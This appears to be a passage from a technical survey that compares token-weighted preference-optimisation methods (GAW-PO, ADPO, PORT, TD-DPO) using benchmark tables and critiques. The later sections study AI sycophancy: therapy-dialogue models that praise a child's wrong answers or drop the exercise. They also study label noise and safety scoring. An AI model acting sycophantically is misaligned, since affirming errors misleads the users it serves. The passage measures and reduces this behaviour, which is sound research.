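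### Results on Olmo 3

The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model already fine-tuned on instructions, on about 209,000 preference pairs from the dataset its developers used for DPO. They kept only English pairs with a single exchange and at most 2,048 tokens. The scores below are percentages averaged over three runs, with β = 0.1.

| Benchmark | Subject | Before | DPO | GAW-PO |
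|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 5.73 | 6.28 | 7.36 |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 6.88 | 8.33 | 7.95 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 67.70 | 68.69 | 70.35 |
| Omega 500 | Mathematics | 11.53 | 12.27 | 11.60 |
| AGI Eval | Reasoning | 58.51 | 60.31 | 61.15 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 44.40 | 45.45 | 49.81 |
| HumanEval+ | Coding | 68.84 | 71.63 | 73.52 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding | 20.30 | 21.36 | 24.78 |
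| MBPP+ | Coding | 56.38 | 56.71 | 57.73 |
| GPQA | Science questions | 31.47 | 33.26 | 29.76 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 66.75 | 66.91 | 67.92 |
| Average | | 39.86 | 41.02 | 41.99 |

GAW-PO had the highest average score of all the methods tested, including TIS-DPO. It beat DPO by 0.97 points on average, and nearly three-quarters of that lead came from BBH and LiveCodeBench. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GAW-PO scored 3.5 points below DPO and 1.7 points below the model before preference training.

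The comparison has a serious flaw, because GAW-PO's learning rate was five times DPO's (0.00001 against 0.000002). When Dutulescu and colleagues later gave both methods the higher rate, the two behaved similarly at high values of β. Much of GAW-PO's lead in the table may therefore come from the learning rate rather than the token weights.

### Lower values of β

The stronger evidence for GAW-PO comes from small values of β, which let the policy move far from the reference model. Dutulescu and colleagues trained both methods with seven values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002, this time with the same learning rate. DPO did best near 0.02, got much worse below that, and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO remained stable and reached its best average, 47.82 percent, at 0.002. This was higher than DPO's average at any β.

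Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised GAW-PO's average by nearly six points, a much larger gain than those in the main comparison. BBH rose from 49.81 to 67.79 percent, MATH from 70.35 to 76.63, and GPQA from 29.76 to 35.04, so the weights did not make the GPQA loss in the first experiment unavoidable. At β = 0.1, the policy seems to have stayed too close to its starting point to learn much from the data. The best value was also the lowest tested, so the experiment doesn't show how low β can go before GAW-PO itself starts to fail.

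The comparison would be more useful to a developer if it included length-normalised DPO, because that would show whether a simple correction for length also prevents some of the collapse. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this loss for the earlier OLMo 2 model, dividing each response's log-ratio by its length and setting β to 5. For two responses of 500 tokens, this is the same as ordinary DPO with β = 0.01, but longer responses get a smaller coefficient per token.

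### Uniform and random weights

All GAW-PO weights are below one, so the method weakens the total penalty on rejected responses as well as redistributing it. To separate the two effects, Dutulescu and colleagues ran two controls at β = 0.002. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of the learned weights. The other gave each rejected token a random weight between zero and one. The table shows the scores in percent for seven benchmarks and the average over all eleven.

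| Benchmark | GAW-PO | Uniform weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 76.63 | 76.71 | 76.61 |
| BBH | 67.79 | 64.96 | 63.96 |
| HumanEval+ | 75.35 | 62.40 | 53.88 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.01 | 28.01 | 26.15 |
| MBPP+ | 59.11 | 55.85 | 54.20 |
| GPQA | 35.04 | 34.75 | 34.82 |
| MMLU | 69.98 | 68.03 | 67.86 |
| Average of all 11 | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

Uniform weights prevented the collapse almost entirely, without any information about individual tokens. The loss helps to explain this. If *R_w* and *R_l* are the summed log-ratios of the two responses, the uniform version compares them as

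$$\beta(R_w-0.489R_l)=0.489\,\beta(R_w-R_l)+0.511\,\beta R_w$$

The first part is the ordinary DPO gap with about half the β. The second rewards a higher probability for the chosen response, so the policy can no longer improve just as much by lowering both probabilities. GAW-PO also includes this reward. For example, DPO's updates to the shared opening "The sum is" cancel, whereas GAW-PO makes these words more likely because their weight is one in the chosen response and at most 0.73 in the rejected one.

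Adding a term that explicitly rewards the likelihood of the chosen responses can also work. *GroupDPO* (2026) trained the same Olmo model with a variant of DPO that compares groups of responses. Without the term, the model averaged 38.2 percent on six mathematics benchmarks after 200 steps and zero at the end of training. With the term and the same β, it finished at 46.5 percent.

The learned weights still beat the uniform ones by 2.09 points, but more than half of that lead comes from HumanEval+. On the other ten benchmarks, the average lead is 1.0 point. The HumanEval+ score was also sensitive to small changes in the method. When Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the single dataset average with the averages of two clusters of chosen responses, the score dropped from 75.35 to 63.01 percent, about the same as with uniform weights. With four or eight clusters, it returned to about 75.6. Scores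 on the other two coding tests changed much less, so the swing could come from a habit such as how the model formats its code.

Smaller leads on BBH, MBPP+ and MMLU are well outside the variation between runs, except on MBPP+ in the first experiment, so the choice of weights probably matters somewhat. The random control is weaker evidence of this, because its weights covered the full range from zero to one, while the learned weights stayed between 0.27 and 0.73. It therefore added more noise as well as removing the link to particular tokens. As with TIS-DPO, shuffling the learned weights would have been a fairer test.

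### Mathematics and reasoning

One suspected reason for SePO's weak results in mathematics is that training on scattered tokens leaves gaps in a chain of reasoning. GAW-PO avoids such gaps by giving every token in the chosen response full weight. With GAW-PO, the model's MATH score rose from 67.70 percent before preference training to 76.63 percent at the lowest β. This gain is consistent with the idea that a model needs the whole of a good solution to learn from it, but doesn't test it, because none of the runs removed tokens from chosen responses.

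Choosing which rejected tokens to spare didn't improve mathematics scores either. The three kinds of weights gave practically the same score on MATH and similar scores on the other mathematics tests, where uniform or random weights sometimes scored higher. On the reasoning tests, GAW-PO scored clearly higher than uniform weights on BBH but only slightly higher on AGI Eval.

Evidence from reinforcement learning makes this surprising. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO on mathematics problems. Correct answers gained the least probability when the model's wrong answers to the same question were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. Their method weakens the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that most limit the correct answers' gain in probability. Those tokens often matched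 key reasoning steps. The method consistently outperformed GRPO on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

Deng and colleagues also found that removing the penalties altogether lowered average performance by 1.3 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Wrong answers therefore provide a useful signal, which a method would lose if it spared too many of their tokens. In these experiments, the model wrote its own answers to math problems during training, whereas GAW-PO used a fixed dataset on many subjects, where rejected responses may share fewer reasoning steps with the chosen ones.

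GAW-PO also assumes that the chosen response is worth protecting, which may not always hold. In *Olmo 3* (2025), fine-tuning a reasoning version of the model directly on the chosen responses in its preference data made it worse on every evaluation task, while DPO on the same data improved it. A model can evidently learn from the contrast between two responses even when the chosen one is not worth imitating. With such data, some loss of probability for the chosen response could be harmless or even desirable.

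Dutulescu and colleagues report benchmark scores but not the log-probabilities of the chosen responses during training. Their experiments show that GAW-PO tolerates a low β, but not that it does so by preventing likelihood displacement. They acknowledge testing only one model family and one dataset, without open-ended benchmarks scored by a judge, multi-turn conversations or languages other than English. The results therefore can't be compared directly with the chat scores of ConfPO or AttentionPO.

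They also note that the probe is only a stand-in for the full set of parameters, and that other ways of turning scores into weights might work better. Calculating the weights takes about one and a half times as much computing as a training run, although several runs can share them. The weights also stay fixed while the policy's gradients change. They are most likely to become outdated at β = 0.002, where the policy can move furthest from the model that produced them, yet GAW-PO did best there. Recalculating the weights halfway through such a run would show whether the original ones still identify the right tokens.

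## Leaving out the most frequent tokens (ADPO)

GAW-PO needs a gradient for every rejected token before training starts, while Anisotropic DPO (ADPO) needs only a count of the tokens. Saini, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, remove the most common tokens from the DPO loss in every response, chosen or rejected. "Anisotropic" refers to the unequal coefficients. (Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, uses the same acronym for a different method, Anchored Direct Preference Optimization.)

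### The mask and the loss

A token type is one entry in the model's vocabulary, such as the comma. ADPO counts how often each type *v* occurs in the responses of the first 4,000 training pairs, chosen and rejected together, and divides by the total number of tokens to get a frequency *f*(*v*). The weights and the loss for one pair are

$$w(v)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(v)\le 0.002\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t w(y_{w,t})\,\rho_t(y_w)-\beta\sum_t w(y_{l,t})\,\rho_t(y_l)\Big)$$

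where ρ is the token log-ratio. A type drops out if it accounts for more than one token in 500. With Llama 3's tokenizer this removes 50 types, among them "the", "and", the comma, line breaks and the asterisks that mark bold text. The masked tokens stay in the context, and the mask never changes during training.

Because the weight depends only on the token's type, a token has the same weight in both responses. The shared opening "The sum is" therefore cancels exactly, as it does in DPO. SePO, ConfPO, TIS-DPO and GAW-PO can prevent it from cancelling.

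The mask also changes the weight each pair gets in the update. Let *k* be β times the gap between the two responses' summed log-ratios over the retained tokens, and let *h* be the same quantity for the frequent tokens. A DPO step follows σ(−*k* − *h*)∇(*k* + *h*), and an ADPO step follows σ(−*k*)∇*k*. The mask therefore removes both the frequent tokens' gradient and their effect on the sigmoid factor, which is the pair's weight.

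Suppose *k* is 1 and *h* is 2. DPO treats the pair as nearly learned and multiplies its gradient by 0.05, while ADPO multiplies it by 0.27. If *h* is −2 instead, DPO's factor rises to 0.73 and ADPO's stays at 0.27. Compared with DPO, ADPO therefore trains more on pairs that DPO separates mainly through common words, and less on pairs where only the common words favour the wrong response. At the start of training, all log-ratios are zero, so both factors are 0.5.

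### Do frequent tokens carry any preference?

With Qwen's tokenizer, 69 token types make up 55.1 percent of all response tokens in HH-RLHF and 85.9 percent of the tokens shared by the two responses in a pair. The concentration is lower in UltraFeedback, where masks of 50 to 53 types cover 36 to 41 percent of the tokens and about half of the shared ones, depending on the tokenizer.

Saini and colleagues tested whether these tokens matter to people by editing held-out HH responses and using PairRM, a frozen reward model, to pick the better response in each pair. They then compared these picks with the human labels.

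| Text that PairRM scored | Agreement with human labels (%) | Average reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8 | 1.90 |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7 | 0.09 |
| Frequent tokens deleted | 61.4 | 0.97 |
| As many random tokens deleted | 56.7 | 0.60 |

Given only the frequent tokens, PairRM did little better than guessing, and deleting them reduced its performance less than deleting the same number of tokens at random. But a string of commas and articles is nothing like the text PairRM was trained to judge, so PairRM would probably score near chance on it even if the choice of common words mattered in a sentence. Deleting the frequent tokens also reduced PairRM's lead over guessing by more than a third, though some of that loss must come from broken sentences.

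In a separate test that didn't use the reward model, Saini and colleagues measured whether each type appeared more in chosen or rejected responses in one set of UltraFeedback pairs, then checked whether the same tendency held in 1,961 other pairs. With Llama 3's tokenizer, the signal was about five times as strong for the retained types as for the frequent ones, but it was tiny for both. The retained types scored 0.0016 and the frequent types 0.0003 on a measure that would reach 1 if every type appeared only in chosen or only in rejected responses. Knowing which words a response contains, without their order, is therefore almost no help in predicting which response was chosen, whether the words are rare or common.

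There are also reasons to expect some frequent tokens to matter. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared models before and after alignment training and found that it mainly changed stylistic tokens, such as discourse markers, transitional words and safety disclaimers. These aren't the same as the most frequent tokens, but some frequent tokens, such as line breaks and bold markers, are also stylistic. And if a token's score measures a change in outlook, a full stop in place of a comma can matter a lot, because it ends the sentence before the claim can be qualified.

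### Why masking might help

The proposed mechanism is gradient entanglement, in which the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses point in similar directions on shared parameters. Saini and colleagues found that leaving out the frequent tokens lowered the average cosine similarity between the two gradients at every DPO checkpoint they measured.

Leaving out random tokens might also lower the similarity between the gradients. If each token's gradient is a common direction plus noise, a sum over fewer tokens contains relatively more noise, so two such sums are less similar. The plot compares only the full and frequency-masked gradients, so it doesn't show whether the drop comes from removing frequent tokens in particular or from removing tokens in general. Entanglement would be expected to lower the probability of the chosen responses, but the paper doesn't report whether they kept more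 of it under ADPO.

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, reach a similar position without counting frequencies. They point out that DPO pushes a token shared by the chosen and rejected responses in opposite directions, and that these pushes may cancel. This is a puzzling reason to remove such tokens, since pushes that cancel completely do no harm. Removing the tokens can only help by eliminating the part that doesn't cancel or by changing the sigmoid factor.

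The AAO method compares the embeddings of the tokens in the two responses and gives a token less weight if the other response contains a close match. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 45.9 percent under DPO to 48.1 percent under AAO, and the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 29.6 to 42.7 percent. Random weights gave a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO on all four models. These results give some support for treating shared content differently, but AAO also adds a term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen response, and the GroupDPO results suggest that such a term can help by itself.

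### Results on two chat models

Saini and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preference pairs made from the models' own answers. Each model answered every UltraFeedback prompt five times, and the reward model ArmoRM picked the best and worst answers. DPO and ADPO used the same β (0.01) and the same learning rate, so this comparison is better controlled than GAW-PO's main one.

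| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 50.43 | 34.9 | 7.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | ADPO | 53.06 | 36.5 | 7.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | 49.72 | 52.1 | 8.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ADPO | 52.78 | 53.4 | 8.53 |

ADPO gained about three points on AlpacaEval with each model and less on the other tests. The paper gives uncertainties of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points for the win rates but doesn't explain how they were calculated. Arena-Hard's standard error is about two points, much larger than the uncertainties the paper gives for it, so the gains of 1.3 and 1.6 points on that benchmark are weak evidence. The AlpacaEval gains are more convincing because they are larger and nearly the same for both models.

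### A narrow optimum

The most surprising results come from changing the mask. All runs below used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a separate reward model, FsFairX, computed the mean reward.

| Types left out of the loss | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 50.43 | 2.15 |
| About 25 most frequent | 48.15 | 1.65 |
| About 50 most frequent (ADPO) | 53.06 | 2.20 |
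| About 100 most frequent | 42.70 | 1.44 |
| 50 at random | 50.18 | 2.14 |
| 50 of middle frequency | 49.72 | 2.11 |
| 50 of low frequency | 49.55 | 2.14 |
| None, but more weight on rarer types | 50.62 | 2.16 |

The results don't fit a smooth relation in which more common tokens should count less. Removing the 25 most common token types lowered the win rate by 2.3 points, though it should have brought part of the benefit if frequent tokens merely diluted the signal. Removing another 25 raised the win rate by 4.9 points. The mean reward fell by 0.5 with 25 types removed and by 0.7 with 100, but rose by only 0.05 with 50. Soft weighting by frequency brought almost no improvement.

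The random, middle and low-frequency masks remove hardly any tokens, so they are weak evidence that frequency is the right criterion, as Saini and colleagues claim. In a separate analysis with Qwen's tokenizer, Saini and colleagues show that it takes about 20,900 randomly drawn types to cover as many tokens as the 52 most frequent ones. At that rate, 50 random types would cover about 0.1 percent of the tokens, while the frequent mask covers more than a third. The random run is therefore practically a repeat of DPO, and the low-frequency run must be even closer.

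The two runs scored within a point of DPO, which gives a rough idea of how much the win rate varies between nearly identical runs. ADPO's lead of 2.6 points is well outside that range, and so are the losses at 25 and 100 types. Chance therefore does not easily explain either the lead or the narrow optimum.

A proper control would train with randomly chosen token types that cover the same share of tokens as the frequent ones. Saini and colleagues built such masks, but only to count tokens. At equal coverage, the frequent types included 49 percent of the tokens shared within pairs, and the random types included 37 percent on average. This confirms that frequent words tend to be shared, as expected, but doesn't show how the matched masks would affect training.

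Other studies give mixed evidence on whether dropping tokens at random helps. In the ConfPO experiments, random selection did worse than training on every token. But SamPO also drops tokens at random, and in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* it raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 23.2 to 32.0 percent, more than three times ADPO's gain. SamPO equalises the number of terms from the two responses. ADPO only reduces the difference, as does the DPO version of ConfPO, and some of ADPO's benefit could come from this.

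### Digits and the end of the answer

Saini and colleagues describe the masked types as function words, punctuation, Markdown or code symbols, and whitespace. The full lists in their audit also include digits, such as 1 to 4 for Llama 3 and 0 to 5 for Qwen. The audit used a published UltraFeedback set, so the masks in the training runs may differ slightly.

This matters because Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. If the chosen answer is "The sum is 42, as required" and the rejected one is "The sum is 41, as required", ADPO would give no direct weight to the only error, because "4", "2" and "1" are all on the list. It would still train on "required", which follows the right number in one answer and the wrong one in the other. Llama 3's tokenizer treats 42 as a single token that isn't on the list, so ADPO would still train on the correct number directly. The paper reports no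 dedicated mathematics or programming benchmark, where masked digits, tabs and equals signs would be most likely to cause trouble.

The lists also contain the token that ends a response. Each response has one, so its frequency is one divided by the average response length, which exceeds the threshold of 0.002 when responses average fewer than 500 tokens. Responses in the audit averaged about 397 tokens with Qwen's tokenizer. If they had averaged more than 500, the token would have stayed in the loss, even though its meaning would be the same.

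The end-of-text token ranks 45th on Llama 3's list. A mask of 25 types would keep it and a mask of 50 would drop it, so ADPO's best setting may differ from the weaker one in whether the model is directly trained on when to stop. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mask of 100 types also drops the token and did worst. The effect also depends on which end marker the training code added, because Llama's chat models normally end a turn with a different marker that isn't on the list. Qwen's list contains the marker that ends its chat turns.

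DPO has a known tendency to make answers too long. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that a Pythia model trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in its training data. In their dialogue data, the preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76. Masking the end token could make this better or worse, because it removes both the training signal to stop where preferred answers stop and the signal to keep writing where rejected answers stopped. Saini and colleagues don't report response lengths. Those lengths, and a run that masks the same token types except the end token, would show how much of the gain depends on masking the end token.

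### What this means for methods that estimate token rewards

A frequency table contains no information about what people prefer. If it works as well as a trained scorer, the scorer's estimates may add little beyond ignoring common words. ADPO scored higher than SePO, SparsePO and TGDPO in its own paper's tests, and AttentionPO's results with first-layer attention suggest something similar. For any method that spends compute on estimating token rewards, a good control would be a frequency mask that removes the same number of tokens and is used with the same loss.

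Zhao and colleagues point out that a large log-ratio in these estimates can mean that the model has learned a real preference at that position, or only that the reference model was uncertain there. Counting how often tokens occur avoids this noise, but it can't distinguish a "1" that numbers a list from a "1" that makes a sum wrong. Token rewards are most likely to be worth estimating where the same token is harmless in one place and decisive in another.

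ADPO also has some overhead, despite its "zero-overhead" label. Counting tokens takes almost no computing, but testing each threshold takes a full training run, and two of the three thresholds tested left the model worse than plain DPO. The worst lowered the score by 7.7 points, nearly three times what the best one gained. A developer with a new dataset or tokenizer can't assume that 0.002 is still the right threshold, and training a small scorer might take less computing than a few extra runs of the large model.

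## Tests on mislabelled preferences, sycophancy and safety

Chat benchmarks reward answers that a judge likes, so a model may score well even though it has learned from wrong labels or agrees with users who are mistaken. Of the methods covered so far, TIS-DPO has the most direct evidence on safety. Models trained with it gave a much larger share of safe answers than models trained with DPO. Yang and colleagues also trained with SePO on HH-RLHF, which includes preferences about harmlessness, but they measured the result with chat benchmarks.

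### How PORT treats doubtful labels

If a pair's labels are swapped, DPO raises the probability of the worse answer. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 20 to 40 percent of the labels in commonly used preference datasets are wrong. Most methods for handling noisy labels act on whole pairs. For example, Dr.DPO weights each pair, and SamS chooses which pairs to train on.

PORT (Preference Optimization via Robust Token-level reweighting) gives each position in a pair its own weight. Suppose a pair has probability η of carrying a swapped label. The average gradient on the noisy data then differs from the gradient on clean data. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on this difference and add a penalty for weights that stray far from uniform. The weights that minimise the total are

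$$w_t^*\propto e^{-\lambda\,\eta\,\|\nabla\delta_t\|}, \qquad \delta_t=\rho_t(y_w)-\rho_t(y_l)$$

where ρ is the token log-ratio and a larger λ makes the weights less uniform. Since η belongs to the whole pair, only the size of the gradient distinguishes one position from another within it. Positions with large gradients get less weight, which is the reverse of ConfPO's rule. There is some sense in both rules, because a token with a large gradient does the most good when the label is right and the most harm when it is wrong.

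Nobody knows η for a real pair, and measuring every gradient would be expensive. PORT therefore uses the model's token probabilities instead. It pools the probabilities of all chosen and rejected tokens in a batch and gives each token a rank *F*, the share of the pool with a lower probability. The weight is

$$w_t=\gamma\,e^{-\kappa\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})}$$

with γ = 1.5 and κ = 0.3 in the experiments. Suppose "42" has a rank of 0.6 and "41" has a rank of 0.2. If the label correctly prefers "42", the difference in the exponent is −0.4 and the weight is 1.69. If the label is swapped, the difference is +0.4 and the weight is 1.33. The push in the wrong direction is therefore about a fifth weaker than the push in the right direction would have been.

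In effect, PORT gives a label less weight when the model's predictions contradict it. This helps if the predictions are right. But if the model wrongly assigns high probability to 41 as the sum, PORT gives the correct label less weight and weakens a needed correction.

This rule is also quite far from the theory. Swapping the two responses leaves the size of the gradient in the first formula unchanged but reverses the sign of the rank difference. Zhu and colleagues support the substitution with a correlation of 0.45, over 8,752 tokens, between the rank difference and the gradient size multiplied by simulated noise, but this accounts for only a fifth of the variation. PORT also pairs tokens by position, which is as questionable here as in TBPO.

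With these settings, the weights can range from 1.11 to 2.02, so every token counts for more than it does in ordinary DPO, even those PORT is supposed to suppress. If the average weight is near 1.5, much of the change amounts to raising β from 0.1 to 0.15. In a search over settings, changing γ affected the margin on held-out pairs much more than changing κ did. DPO with β = 0.15 would have been a simple and informative control.

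### Training with swapped labels

Zhu and colleagues corrupted the labels in two ways. The first flips each label at random with the same probability. The second flips labels more often when the two answers are close in quality, as might happen when annotators find a choice difficult. For the main safety experiment, they trained models on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH data. A classifier then judged the models' answers to 100 prompts from PKU-Beaver, a separate safety dataset. The table gives the percentage of answers it judged safe.

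| Training | 20% random flips | 30% random flips | 40% random flips | 40% noise, mostly on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45 | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Dr.DPO | 52 | 50 | 48 | 44 |
| β-DPO | 54 | 51 | 47 | 43 |
| SamS | 53 | 53 | 46 | 43 |
| PORT | 56 | 55 | 53 | 49 |

PORT's lead over DPO is large and grows with the noise. Its lead over the best alternative is only two percentage points at the two lower flip rates and five at the highest. Each share has a standard error of about five points, although the comparison is somewhat more precise because every method was tested on the same prompts.

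On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, the researchers flipped 30 percent of the labels and averaged results over three runs. LLaMA2-7B's average score from a separate reward model was 2.66 after DPO, 3.42 after β-DPO, 3.68 after SamS and 3.82 after PORT. The difference between SamS and PORT is smaller than PORT's standard deviation of 0.23. With Qwen3-4B, SamS had a slightly higher GPT-4 win rate than PORT (53.8 against 53.6 percent). The DPO-trained Qwen model won 46.3 percent of its comparisons with the starting model, so DPO training on these labels seems to have made it worse.

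GPT-4 also compared the safety answers with the starting model's, but these win rates are hard to treat as separate evidence. Across the 30 results with random flips, any two with the same share of safe answers have win rates within 0.1 points of each other. Such close agreement is very surprising for two different judges and only 100 prompts.

The share of safe answers is also a flawed measure, because it counts both clear refusals and rambling as safe. In the sample that Zhu and colleagues print, a user asks for help harming a relative, and the PORT model replies with a long, unrelated account of a family's Mother's Day. The classifier correctly labels this harmless, but a model that rambles whenever it gets a difficult request isn't well aligned.

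The experiments don't include a run with the original labels, so they don't show how much PORT hurts performance when the labels are good. They also don't compare it with other token-level methods. To test whether weighting individual tokens matters, the researchers could have given every position in a pair that pair's average PORT weight. Without this control, the gain could come from giving less weight to doubtful pairs, which the pair-level methods already do.

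Random mistakes may also be easier to handle than a consistent bias. If annotators tend to prefer flattering answers and the model already writes flattery fluently, the labels match the model's own tendencies, so nothing would cause PORT to lower the weights.

### Finding the flattering words with TD-DPO

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied it in Chinese dialogues where the model acts as a therapist for an autistic child. When the child makes a mistake, the therapist should withhold praise, repeat or simplify the question, and offer help. A sycophantic model treats the mistake as correct, or follows the child to a new subject and drops the exercise.

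To build preference pairs, Lai and colleagues took real dialogues and had GPT-4.1 replace the child's last reply with a false statement or an evasion. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on therapy dialogues then answered as the therapist. GPT-4.1 corrected sycophantic answers with as few changes as possible and rewrote good answers to be sycophantic. The sycophantic version was the rejected response in each pair. An expert removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing.

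TD-DPO (Token-level Difference DPO) compares the two responses directly and needs no importance scores. It finds the longest stretch of text they share, then repeats the search in the remaining parts. Anything left over counts as a difference. In the rejected response, differing tokens get a weight of 2 and shared tokens get 0.5. All tokens in the chosen response keep a weight of 1.

For the pair "The sum is 42, as required" and "The sum is 41, as required", the rejected "41" gets a weight of 2 and the other six rejected tokens get 0.5 each. As in GAW-PO, the terms for the shared opening "The sum is" no longer cancel, and training makes that opening more likely.

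The rule detects differences in wording, whether or not they are errors. If a rejected answer says "great" where the chosen one says "good", the rule gives "great" a weight of 2. If two people write the answers independently, nearly every token may count as a difference. The method therefore depends on carefully edited pairs, and even these were less alike than one would expect. Their average similarity, measured by edit distance, was 37 percent in the training set and lower for pairs about evasive replies.

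Sycophancy also made up a large share of the text. When GPT-4o marked the smallest sycophantic parts of 503 responses, they covered 43 percent of the characters on average. But the responses were usually only 13 to 17 characters long, so one flattering phrase could take up half the text.

### Less sycophancy in therapy dialogues

Lai and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on therapy dialogues, then trained each on the preference pairs. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Repetition is the share of four-item sequences that repeat an earlier one in the same answer.

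| Training | Non-sycophantic answers (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 58.2 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| ConfPO | 70.3 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| SimPO | 77.5 | 7.9 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 86.8 | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| DPO without shared tokens | 87.9 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
| OTPO | 90.1 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| TD-DPO | 92.3 | 7.8 | 0.3 |

TD-DPO's lead over DPO was ten of the 182 test answers. On the other two models the lead was more than nine points, and a human expert also rated TD-DPO highest on all three. The lead over OTPO on Qwen was only four answers, and it reversed when DeepSeek-V4 was the judge.

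The source of the training data mattered about as much as the method. TD-DPO's score fell to 85.7 percent when Qwen2.5-32B wrote the edits instead of GPT-4.1, and to 87.9 percent when the request for minimal edits was dropped. Dropping that request also lowered DPO's score from 86.8 to 84.1 percent.

The clearest benefit of TD-DPO is in how the answers end. DPO nearly doubled their length and made them repetitive. In one example, the model corrected the child and then kept asking the same question. Lai and colleagues found that DPO had lowered the probability of stopping at the end of a reference answer, while TD-DPO left it almost unchanged. DPO also changed the probabilities of shared tokens more than TD-DPO did, although both methods changed those of the differing tokens by similar amounts. This is fairly direct evidence that training on all tokens can damage text unrelated to the preference.

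Removing the shared tokens completely, by setting their weight to zero, also prevented most of the repetition but did little for sycophancy. It gave 87.9 percent non-sycophantic answers, compared with 90.1 percent for the closest version, which used weights of 2 and 0.5 in both responses. The difference is four answers, which is only weak evidence that soft weights work better than hard selection here. Applying the unequal weights only to the chosen response was clearly worse, at 80.8 percent, and brought the repetition back.

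The study also checked ConfPO's assumption that improbable tokens are the ones that matter. Differing tokens had an average probability of 0.39, against 0.61 for shared ones, so a token's probability helps somewhat in identifying them. But ConfPO's selection matched the differing tokens with an F1 score of only 0.63, compared with 0.59 for a random selection of the same size. The F1 score accounts for both missed tokens and false alarms. One in ten differing tokens had a probability above 0.93, and ConfPO would normally leave such high-probability flattery out of the loss. On this evidence, ConfPO's selection was hardly better than chance, although differing tokens are only a stand-in for the words that matter.

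Its poor benchmark result may also be due to the choice of β. Lai and colleagues list the same settings for every method, including β = 0.08. DPO adds up log-ratios, while SimPO and ConfPO average log-probabilities. For answers of about ten tokens, averaging makes the gap between two responses roughly ten times smaller, so a β that suits DPO may not suit SimPO or ConfPO.

### What the sycophancy test leaves out

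In every test dialogue, the child's last reply is wrong or evasive. A model that never agreed with anything could therefore get a perfect score. A better test would also include correct replies and count how often the model wrongly rejects them.

The checks on retained ability partly cover this. On ordinary therapy dialogues, TD-DPO's replies were about as long as before preference training and nearly as similar in meaning to the reference replies. However, TD-DPO made the reference replies less likely, raising their negative log-likelihood from 2.25 to 2.51. DPO raised it to 2.71 and ConfPO to 2.32. Three clinicians rated 50 simulated dialogues in which GPT-4o played the child, and gave TD-DPO the best overall score of the models tested.

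All of these checks concern autism dialogue, so they don't show whether the model kept its knowledge, mathematics or coding ability, or whether it became less sycophantic with other users.

A further experiment used multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer, which a good model accepts when it is correct and rejects when it is wrong. TD-DPO reached 73.5 percent accuracy, against 70.8 for DPO and 71.5 for the best alternative. Lai and colleagues trained new models for this test on questions from the same dataset, so the result shows that the method works somewhat on a second task. They present it as evidence of transfer, but it does not show that a model trained on therapy dialogues becomes more honest elsewhere. The test set had only about 250 questions, so the lead over DPO is about one standard error.

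### Training on the beginning of an answer

Another way to select tokens is by position. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut off the end of every chosen and rejected response before training. For DPO, this is the same as giving the later tokens zero weight, because a token's probability depends only on the text before it.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on Skywork, a dataset of 80,000 preference pairs, and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0. They also trained Gemma 2B reward models on truncated data and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The last four columns show accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions for four training datasets. People wrote the responses in SHP.

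| Part of each response kept | DPO, length-controlled win rate (%) | Safety accuracy, Skywork (%) | UltraFeedback (%) | RLHFlow (%) | SHP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.9 | 82.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 79.1 |
| First 50% | 25.2 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 66.2 | 80.5 |
| First 40% | 24.9 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 78.3 |
| First 33% | 23.5 | 81.6 | 73.8 | 59.9 | 77.0 |
| First 25% | 21.1 | 80.3 | 67.6 | 60.8 | 75.9 |

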